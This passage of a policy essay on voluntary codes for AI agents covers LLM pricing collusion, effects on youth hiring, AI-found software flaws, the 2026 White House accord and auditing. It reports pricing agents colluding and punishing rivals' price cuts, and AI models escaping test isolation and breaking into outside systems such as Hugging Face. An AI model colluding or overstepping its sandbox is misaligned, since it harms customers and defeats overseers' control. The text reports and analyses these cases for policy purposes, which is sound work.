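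Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would behave this way. Two agents set prices for competing products, and each could see both prices and its own sales. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-term profit but said nothing about collusion, price wars or who was setting the other price. The agents soon charged more than competing sellers would be expected to. Prices were higher still when the prompt repeated that long-term profit mattered, and lower when it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

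Real competitors differ from each other more than these two agents did, so Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents ran mainly on the model DeepSeek-R1 and did not know how customers would respond to a price. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period, and limited what some agents could see of their rival's past prices. They compared the results with the competitive price, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone.

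| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents on models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals or information weakened collusion, and so did having five sellers. Using models of different sizes hardly weakened it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A rule that sellers must use different models could therefore reduce shared failures without lowering prices.

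Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, question whether high prices prove collusion. Human cartels last because members punish anyone who undercuts them. To look for punishment, Tran and Yu copied a simulated market partway through a run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by, for example, 10%, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only one, which ran on GPT-5.2, punished the cut. Others followed fixed rules or settled on particular numbers, and their high prices depended little on what their rivals did.

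Keppo and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that customers pay too much either way, so regulators should look at prices. Checking prices is a good way to find harm, but who can fix it depends on the cause. A seller whose agent overprices because it misreads the market is probably losing money and has a strong reason to correct it. If rival agents punish price cuts, a seller that tells its own agent to charge less will start a price war and lose profit, which puts it in the same position as the software firm that would like to keep its human reviewers.

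A code can still usefully recommend that deployers test a pricing agent against simulated rivals, including the forced price cut, and keep the prompts they used. Deployers can also avoid giving the agent rivals' confidential data through a common supplier, and instruct it not to collude, since the agents that Keppo and colleagues tested on GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. They should repeat the tests after tuning the agent, because a company trying only to improve its earnings could make collusion more stable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically improving prompts for profit had this effect, and that the agents carried the collusion into new markets.

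A seller cannot learn from any of this whether prices across the whole market are too high, and its own rising profit will look like success. A competition authority, or a marketplace that hosts all the sellers, can compare prices before and after sellers start using agents, as the researchers did with German petrol. Either would also have to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation and work out which agents were responsible, both of which *Institutional AI* (2026) lists as open problems. Sellers should not try to do this together, because if competitors met to agree how their agents may set prices, the authority could reasonably suspect them of fixing prices themselves.

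## Effects on jobs and on the balance between attackers and defenders

Agents can also cause indirect harm even when they all work as intended. An online shop whose refund agent makes no mistakes may stop hiring trainees to handle refunds. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software can help a company repair its systems or help a criminal break into them.

### How agents widen the range of automation

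Older software mostly automated routine work, which people could describe in advance as a set of rules. Shavit and colleagues expect agents to make more tasks routine, because agents can adapt to unexpected conditions, gather background information and adjust to a user's preferences. In their radiology example, software that only classifies scans makes a radiologist slightly faster. An agent that also wrote the reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions could leave the radiologist time for many more patients.

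Whether radiologists lose work depends on demand. A hospital with a long waiting list may keep all its radiologists and treat more people, while one without a waiting list may manage with fewer. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) describes similar opposing forces across the economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). AI replaces some labour, but higher productivity can increase demand for it, and the net effect is still uncertain.

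Workers can be worse off even if they keep their jobs. Agents may make a skill less rare, which makes the people who have it easier to replace. For example, a bookkeeper who is one of the few people in town able to prepare a complicated tax return may have to charge less once clients can ask an agent to do it.

Firms gain unequally too. A small firm can use an agent for expertise it could never afford to hire, but a large firm can run more agents and may own data for training specialised ones. Shavit and colleagues do not predict which advantage will matter more. Who benefits also depends on timing, because agents will become reliable at some tasks long before others. People without digital skills or access to technology may benefit least, although agents could narrow that gap, as smartphones did by bringing more people online.

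### Young workers' jobs since 2022

Studies in three countries compared jobs that are more and less exposed to generative AI. The table shows how young people's employment or hiring changed between late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 2026.

| Country and age group | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Number employed | Down 11% | Up 10% |
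| France, 21–29 | New permanent hires | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed group of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. By June 2026, young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to support their own work.

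Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released, and it shrinks when they allow for education. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so high rates do not explain it very well.

Remote work may explain part of the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. They argue that it is premature to blame AI, because the occupations most exposed to it also tend to be those that people can do from home. Employers might hire fewer beginners for remote jobs because, for example, beginners are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after allowing for remote work. The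 disagreement is therefore partly about how well any statistical adjustment can separate the effects of AI from those of remote work when both affected many of the same jobs.

In France too, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most where AI could most easily do or assist with the work (*Generative AI*, Banque de France post, October 2026). The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, and the gap in hiring narrowed with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year. However, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

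Hiring can fall sharply without much change in total employment. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees, of whom 20 leave each year, and it normally hires 20 replacements. If it hires only 15, it has 95 young employees after a year. But if only 15 leave that year as well, it still has 100, even though it has hired five fewer people than usual.

In Canada, the hiring rate fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada analysed labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" of substantial harm from AI. The hiring rate in coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, said it was hard to separate the effects of AI from those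 of US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth.

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting jobs highly exposed to AI, while workers have lost or left those jobs at about the same rate as other jobs. That resembles the American pattern, but the Bank measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. In Norway, which had Europe's highest rate of generative AI use at work in 2025, researchers used three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

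These studies suggest that AI is unlikely to have caused mass job losses by mid-2026. It may have reduced entry-level hiring in the United States and France, but nobody has established by how much. The studies measure exposure to generative AI in general, including chatbots, so they do not isolate the effect of agents. Agents may affect jobs later. Genre and Parpais report that about 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected, on the whole, that AI would moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

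### What a deployer can promise workers

A code can recommend steps for deployers to take before an agent takes over part of a job: giving staff notice, consulting them, retraining them and keeping some entry-level posts. Notice and consultation cost little. The shop could tell its refund staff three months ahead that an agent will take the simple cases. The staff probably know better than their managers which cases only look simple. They might also prefer an agent that helps them to one that replaces them. This difference seems to matter for young workers in the American figures.

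But if firms adjust mainly by hiring less, notice and consultation do not reach most of the people who lose out. A graduate whom the shop would have hired a year earlier does not work there, so nobody consults them. Only a commitment to keep entry-level posts would help that person.

Keeping those posts can be expensive for a firm that does so alone. Suppose it costs $10,000 to train a beginner, and an employer gains $15,000 from one who stays. If 40% leave for a competitor right after training, the expected gain is $9,000, so the firm loses an average of $1,000 on each beginner. Its competitors gain trained staff without paying for the training. Retraining existing staff presents the same problem. Competing firms could share the cost through a joint fund, but a firm that didn't contribute could still recruit the people trained with the fund's money.

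A firm could also appear to meet such a commitment without doing so, for example by calling a job "junior" while requiring three years' experience. A code should therefore base compliance on how many people without experience a firm hires, compared with the firm's average for the three years before it introduced the agent.

There seems to be no prominent example of a deployer publicly accepting all four commitments. The seven practices of Shavit and colleagues include none of them. IMDA advises employers to help staff keep their core skills, but this does not protect the number of jobs. Companies sometimes make job cuts less painful. In autumn 2026, for example, Microsoft was offering voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees, according to an Associated Press report cited by CityNews Toronto. Buyouts compensate people who already have jobs, and Microsoft's may have had little to do with AI.

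Publishing information would cost deployers less than preserving jobs. They could report which tasks agents took over and when, and how many beginners they hired before and after. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see promise in comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but note that researchers often lack good measurements of adoption. Better records would help researchers measure adoption, although early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring.

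A deployer's code cannot levy taxes or provide general training or income support. Someone at a small travel agency may lose their job because its customers now use AI agents, even if they never worked for a company that deploys one. The deployers would not know who that person was. A government can support people who are out of work whatever the cause, and can fund this by taxing firms that signed no code. DG Trésor similarly expects public authorities to help affected workers change occupation. Authorities need not first settle how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI, because an unemployed graduate needs help either way.

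### How the cost of labour protects a target

Security depends partly on how much work an attack takes. Suppose an attempt to break into a small firm takes $500 worth of a criminal's time, succeeds 1% of the time and brings in $20,000 when it does. The expected gain is $200, so the criminal loses an average of $300 per attempt. If an agent reduces the cost of an attempt to $50, the criminal makes an average profit of $150. The firm's defences haven't changed, but to make attacks unprofitable it now has to keep the success rate below 0.25% instead of 2.5%.

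Shavit and colleagues point out that defence also relies on people to monitor computer systems and respond to attacks, and that they can keep up only because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. These staff will fall behind if agents automate attacks before defence, but defenders will gain if monitoring and response become cheaper first. In the example, an agent that watched the firm's network all night might reduce the attacks' success rate to 0.2%, which would make them lose money again.

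The net effect is very hard to predict, and it may differ between fields. A bank's fraud investigators, for example, may cope only because each scam takes a criminal some effort. Agents are also new targets. A defensive agent with access to every computer in a company would be valuable to anyone who could take it over through prompt injection.

### More flaws found than fixed

In 2026, AI made it much easier to find software flaws. By mid-November, the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

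Many of the flaws had probably existed for years before anyone found them, so the increase does not mean that software became twice as dangerous. But the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled too. That share of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 for the 2025 total. The number may rise further, since attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws.

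Some large companies can fix flaws at the new pace. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Its customers still have to install the fixes. Those who delay may be in more danger after a fix is released than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

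Fixes elsewhere have been much slower. As part of its Glasswing programme, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after the software. About 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed. The final proportion should be higher, because the ledger may be out of date and maintainers may have received some reports only recently.

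Suppose a volunteer maintainer receives 50 valid reports at once and can spend five hours a week on them. If each flaw takes four hours to check, fix and test, clearing the backlog will take 40 weeks.

### Giving defenders a head start

Shavit and colleagues recommend investing in technologies that favour defenders. Developers can also give defenders early access to a model that is good at finding flaws. The makers of operating systems, browsers and banking software could then search their own code and release fixes before attackers can use the model.

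Early access helps little if the chosen defenders find flaws but do not fix them. It can also leave out smaller organisations. A hospital without access depends on its suppliers to have access and release fixes in time. Early access has commercial value, so a code should ask developers to publish how they choose participants. Developers could also reserve places for the maintainers of widely used software, and report how many flaws participants find and how many they fix.

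Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer, and the two agree on a date for making it public, often 90 days later. The secrecy protects users while the maintainer prepares a fix, and the deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report. But the practice works poorly when reports arrive faster than people can deal with them. In 90 days, the volunteer in the example could fix about 16 of the 50 flaws, and the other 34 would become public without a fix.

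A longer deadline would give both the volunteer and attackers more time. If an attacker has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw each week, the chance is about 23% over 13 weeks and 55% over 40. The company that reports the flaws can instead reduce the volunteer's work by ranking the flaws by severity and supplying a proposed fix and a test for each. If that cut the work to one hour per flaw, the volunteer could finish in ten weeks.

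Companies can also fund maintainers. At four hours per flaw and $100 an hour, fixing the 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported would cost just under $2 million. The cost could be much higher, because a difficult flaw can take weeks to fix and people who know the software may be hard to hire. A code of practice could still ask companies that report flaws in bulk to help pay for the repairs, since their reports create much of the work.

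Customer checks, in which the developer verifies who customers are and what they plan to do, are meant to keep the most powerful security tools away from attackers. This is difficult because an honest security tester and a criminal may make the same request, such as asking for a way into a particular website. The developer could require the customer to prove control of the site, for example by placing a specific file on it. But a criminal could still test their own copy of a common program and use any flaw they found against other people who run it. The developer would have to judge that risk from the customer's identity and record. Strict checks could also exclude independent researchers, so a code of practice might let the maintainer of a widely used program vouch for them.

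### When other developers do not hold back

A common objection is that such restraint is useless unless every developer joins in. An attacker whom one company refuses can use a model from another that has not signed the code, or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run because its developer has published the trained model. That developer cannot check everyone who runs it or take back the copies. The careful company may then lose sales and deprive honest users of a useful tool without protecting anyone.

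This objection is strong when the other model is equally capable. Defenders lose their head start as soon as attackers can freely use a comparable model, so one leading developer that doesn't give defenders early access can remove the advantage they gained from all the others.

Restricting access to a leading model can still help defenders if open-weight models lag behind it. Suppose an open-weight model can find the same flaws as a restricted one, but appears six months later. If a program has 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 100 a month, 400 remain when attackers get the open-weight model. Without the delay, attackers could have started searching when all 1,000 were there. If each new generation of models has a similar lag, defenders get a new head start each time. A code should therefore seek signatures from the few leading developers first.

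The delay helps much less if repairs are slow. At seven fixes a month, 958 of the 1,000 flaws would remain after six months. The Glasswing figures suggest that faster repairs may do more good than a longer delay. Repairs also do not depend on other developers' cooperation. Once users install a fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw, whichever model they use.

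## Checking whether companies keep voluntary commitments

A voluntary code helps only if developers do what they committed to, and some commitments are easier to check than others. Hospitals that were promised early access to a model will know whether they got it, but outsiders might never find out if a developer stopped monitoring its own models after promising to do so. The people drafting a code therefore have to word each commitment so that a breach could be detected, and give someone the access needed to detect it.

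### Turning a vague promise into a checkable one

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies promised at the White House to "implement robust internal controls" over their most advanced models. A company could say it had kept this promise whether it had a hundred engineers watching its models or one employee reading the logs once a week.

To make the promise checkable, a drafter has to add an action, an owner, a threshold, a date and published evidence. The table shows these additions for one control, the isolation of models during cyberattack tests. This control failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The numbers in the table are only examples.

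| Element | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Action | Before each test, staff try to reach the internet from inside the test environment by every route on a written list |
| Owner | The head of evaluations signs the result and can cancel the test |
| Threshold | No test starts if any attempt succeeds; in monthly drills, the monitor stops at least 19 of 20 planted escape attempts within five minutes |
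| Date | From 31 January 2027 |
| Published evidence | Every quarter, the number of tests, how many failed the check, how many went ahead anyway, and the drill results |

If a company reports that it cancelled four unsafe tests, readers can't tell how careful it was without knowing how many tests it ran and whether it let other unsafe ones go ahead.

A company could still meet the threshold by planting easy escape attempts, so an outsider should choose some of them. It could also keep its promise and still have an accident, as when OpenAI's models escaped through an internal software service that the company had believed was safe. A company should add any newly discovered escape route to its list. A checkable promise lets people establish whether a company did what it said, but they have to judge separately whether that was enough.

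Precise promises also go out of date. A code can set the required result, such as no unplanned access to outside systems, and let companies change the method if they publish the reason. Some details, such as the list of routes to those systems, might help an attacker, so the company could show them to an auditor and publish only the totals.

### The White House commitment of September 2026

The six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, plus a page for signatures. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Donald Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg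 drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The commitment applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four points at length. In summary, each company should:

1. set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
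2. give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems are fixed.

The layers complement each other. If the engineers who run a control miss a fault, the internal team may notice it. If managers ignore that team, the auditor can go to the board. But none of the four points sets a threshold or requires a company to publish anything.

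Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The commitment creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

The original text had no dates either. The companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the government's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The dates below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The right-hand column lists what a checker would still need to know.

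| Commitment | Deadline | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | When the audit must end and who will see the result |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | What the controls have to achieve |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum is |
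| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (an aim) | Whether the public will learn what the committee found |

The dates are an improvement because on 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will have missed a deadline. The promise about the board is weaker. In the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee meets in June could still say it had aimed for January.

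### The case for the commitment and the case against

The commitment came together quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) quotes a source who says Zuckerberg started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. Congress had not agreed on a law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus there "elusive". Without a voluntary promise, there would probably have been no common promise in the short run.

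Supporters also think that companies know best how to control their own models and have good reasons to do so. Trump told reporters that the companies would police one another because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said that the commitment balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

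Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the commitment a start, while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it more like a finished job (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Critics object to relying on companies to police themselves. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), computer scientist Robin Jia pointed to recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that the American people suffer the harm from AI developers' unsafe decisions, so only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce it. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) is less dismissive of voluntary rules but concludes that they need the backing of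 binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Trump's argument that companies have too much to lose works best for failures that outsiders can see. The break-ins by Anthropic's models became known because the company searched its own records. If it had not looked, or had not published what it found, its reputation would not have suffered. Competitors can do little to police one another either, because they cannot see each other's test records.

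An internal team is also of little use if managers can ignore it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The second of the four points will change nothing unless the team has the power to pause a test and the board committee sees every case in which a manager overruled the team.

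It is also hard to tell what the commitment has changed. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to take them. A fair test would compare what each of the six signatories did before 29 September with what it does a year later, and make the same comparison for Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign. If those two improve as much as the signatories, signing probably made little difference.

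### Five ways of checking

A company's own statement is the weakest evidence that it has kept a promise. The table ranks five forms of checking by how hard the result is for the company to control.

| Form of checking | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own statement | A public claim that people can later hold against it | Nobody outside can test it |
| Published evidence | Figures and documents that outsiders can examine | The company chooses what to publish |
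| A hired auditor | Someone outside the company sees internal records | The company picks and pays the auditor, and may keep the report secret |
| An assessor with a right to publish | The public learns of bad results too | The company can limit access or end the arrangement |
| An inspector with legal powers | The company cannot refuse access | The inspector may lack expertise, staff or political support |

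The order can change in practice. A skilled assessor who works in the building may find more than an inspector who visits once a year and doesn't understand the software. But only the inspector can insist on seeing a document the company would prefer to hide.

A checker does not rank highest just because it is a government body. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the federal government review advanced models, but participation is voluntary, so the developer with the most to hide can decline. PBS also reported that reviewers get only 30 days. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes combining a company's internal tests, assessments by qualified outsiders and government tests, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

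There is good evidence that auditors can misreport when companies choose and pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to have outside auditors measure their pollution. Under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

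An auditor who hopes for next year's contract is under the same pressure in both industries, although pollution is easier to measure than the quality of an AI company's controls, and the factories had a legal limit to meet. Under the White House commitment, each company can pick its own auditor. The six signatories could instead pay into a joint fund and let a neutral body assign their auditors.

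An auditor should also choose which records to examine. If a company skipped its isolation check before 5% of its tests, an auditor who draws 60 tests at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped check (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the company chooses the 60 tests, the auditor may find no skipped checks, even after asking for more examples.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories have since let outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

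OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An embedded assessor is more likely than a visiting auditor to notice what a company leaves out of its reports. Someone who sees the daily work might learn that staff had stopped running the isolation check, or that a warning had never reached the board. An auditor who arrives once a year with a list of documents to inspect might not know what to ask for.

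Anthropic likens the METR staff to resident examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and a regulator can act on what they find. METR's staff are there by Anthropic's agreement, and they can only publish their findings and hope someone acts on them.

The limits on what assessors can publish, and when, could matter a great deal. If an assessor finds a serious fault two weeks before a launch and the company asks for publication to be delayed by a month, customers will start using the model before they can read about the fault. A code could cap such delays, for instance at 14 days, and forbid any that last beyond the release. It could also require assessors to mark every redaction and describe the kind of information removed, so that readers would know if a company had cut half a page about one incident.

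Similarly, an assessor whose agreed scope covers only a model's behaviour may have no right to examine the security of the test environment, where the problems in 2026 began. Companies should therefore publish the scope and any requests for access that they refused.

METR now works inside two competing companies, which helps it recognise when one is doing less than the other. It also means that much of the industry's outside checking depends on one organisation, which might hesitate to publish harsh findings if it feared losing access to both companies. Companies could reduce that fear by agreeing to fixed terms that prevent them from ending an assessor's access early because of an unwelcome report.

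These arrangements might count towards the White House commitment, because its third point allows either an auditor or an evaluator. But the commitment does not require the access that METR has at Anthropic. A signatory could also meet the December deadline by hiring a firm for a short review of documents and keeping the report private.

### How companies kept the promises of 2023 and 2024

The seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 also promised outside scrutiny. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* also lists "investments in cybersecurity", a loosely worded commitment that a company could meet by spending almost any amount.

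*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had by then signed the commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and marked each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero because they disclosed nothing that counted. The other five must have averaged about 54% (16 × 17 ÷ 5), close to the average across all the commitments.

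At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more definite promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, explaining how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Four more companies joined later.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would accept or defined the capability level at which they would pause development.

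These criteria are demanding, so a framework that scores 35% can still be useful. A better yardstick is 52%, the score the researchers estimate a company could reach by copying the best practice from each part of the twelve frameworks. Each of those practices is already in at least one company's framework, so the other companies would find it hard to argue that they couldn't include it in theirs.

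The Seoul deadline also made it easy for outsiders to see when a company had not published its framework on time. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that xAI had missed that date (*xAI's promised safety report is MIA*), and the company published its framework in August.

For agents in particular, the best survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 and invited the companies behind them to correct it. They found no published internal safety test results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

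Some of the other companies may have relied on tests of the underlying model. Those tests can't show whether an agent asks before it spends money, because that depends partly on the tools and approval gates the deployer adds. A buyer who wanted to know how often an agent makes unauthorised purchases would have found no answer for most products in the index.

### What public disclosure can and cannot prove

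All three studies relied mainly on what companies made public. Public documents can prove that a company published something on time, or that a framework contains no threshold for pausing. They can also reveal contradictions, such as when a company promised to test every release but its own report omits one.

Scores based on disclosure are much weaker evidence of what companies do internally than of what they publish. Two companies might both promise to protect their model weights. One might keep them on well-guarded machines but publish nothing, for fear of helping thieves. The other might publish a detailed security policy that its staff ignore. The second company would score far better, although its weights would be easier to steal.

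The zeros that Wang and colleagues gave 11 companies for security therefore show that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had protected their models, not that the models were unprotected. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public commitments disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify. For security, a company could do this without revealing its defences by having an assessor confirm that a test attempt to steal its model had failed.

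Scores can also change what companies do. A company that knows the scoring guide may publish whatever earns points with the least effort. If a safety report earns one point for describing the company's tests, two paragraphs may earn the same point as 200 pages of results. Researchers can make it harder to earn points this way by checking some disclosures against other evidence, such as incident reports from customers or the findings of embedded assessors.

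### Twenty years of evidence from the chemical industry

Disclosure scores for AI companies are too recent to show whether a voluntary code reduces harm. The chemical industry has a longer record with such codes. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The association's members had to follow codes on subjects such as pollution prevention and plant safety, but for many years no outsider had to check whether they did.

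In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of the programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. American factories had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so the researchers did not have to rely on the programme's own claims. They weighted each release by its toxicity and allowed for plant size and type of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

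The whole industry became cleaner during those years, so a trade association could have published an impressive chart of its members' falling emissions without showing how non-members compared. Similarly, if the six White House signatories report fewer incidents in 2027, better models or new security software might have reduced incidents at every company, including those that never signed.

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used a more careful method to try to account for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which covers 1988 to 2001. They also found an unfavourable result, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

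The same two researchers found quite a different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by more than half. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If this is right, companies will probably keep promises to prevent agent failures that stop their own business, and neglect promises that protect strangers, such as the person an agent removed from a gym's waiting list.

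The trade association has since required its members to get certificates from independent auditors. The studies cover earlier years, so they are evidence only about a voluntary code without outside checks.

### Free riders, sanctions and certificates

A free rider is a company that enjoys the benefits of a code without keeping its commitments. Suppose signing a code brings a company $3 million a year in extra business because customers trust signatories, and keeping the commitments costs $2 million a year. A signatory that keeps them gains $1 million a year, while one that ignores them gains $3 million as long as nobody notices.

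Honest companies also suffer if customers cannot tell honest signatories from cheats. Once customers suspect that half the signatories are cheating, signing may bring in only $1.5 million a year. Honest companies would then lose $500,000 a year by taking part, which gives them a reason to leave, while the cheats would still make a profit. Unlike a company's decision to adopt agents early, this can happen without pressure from a faster rival, as long as signatories share a good reputation that each can use without paying to comply.

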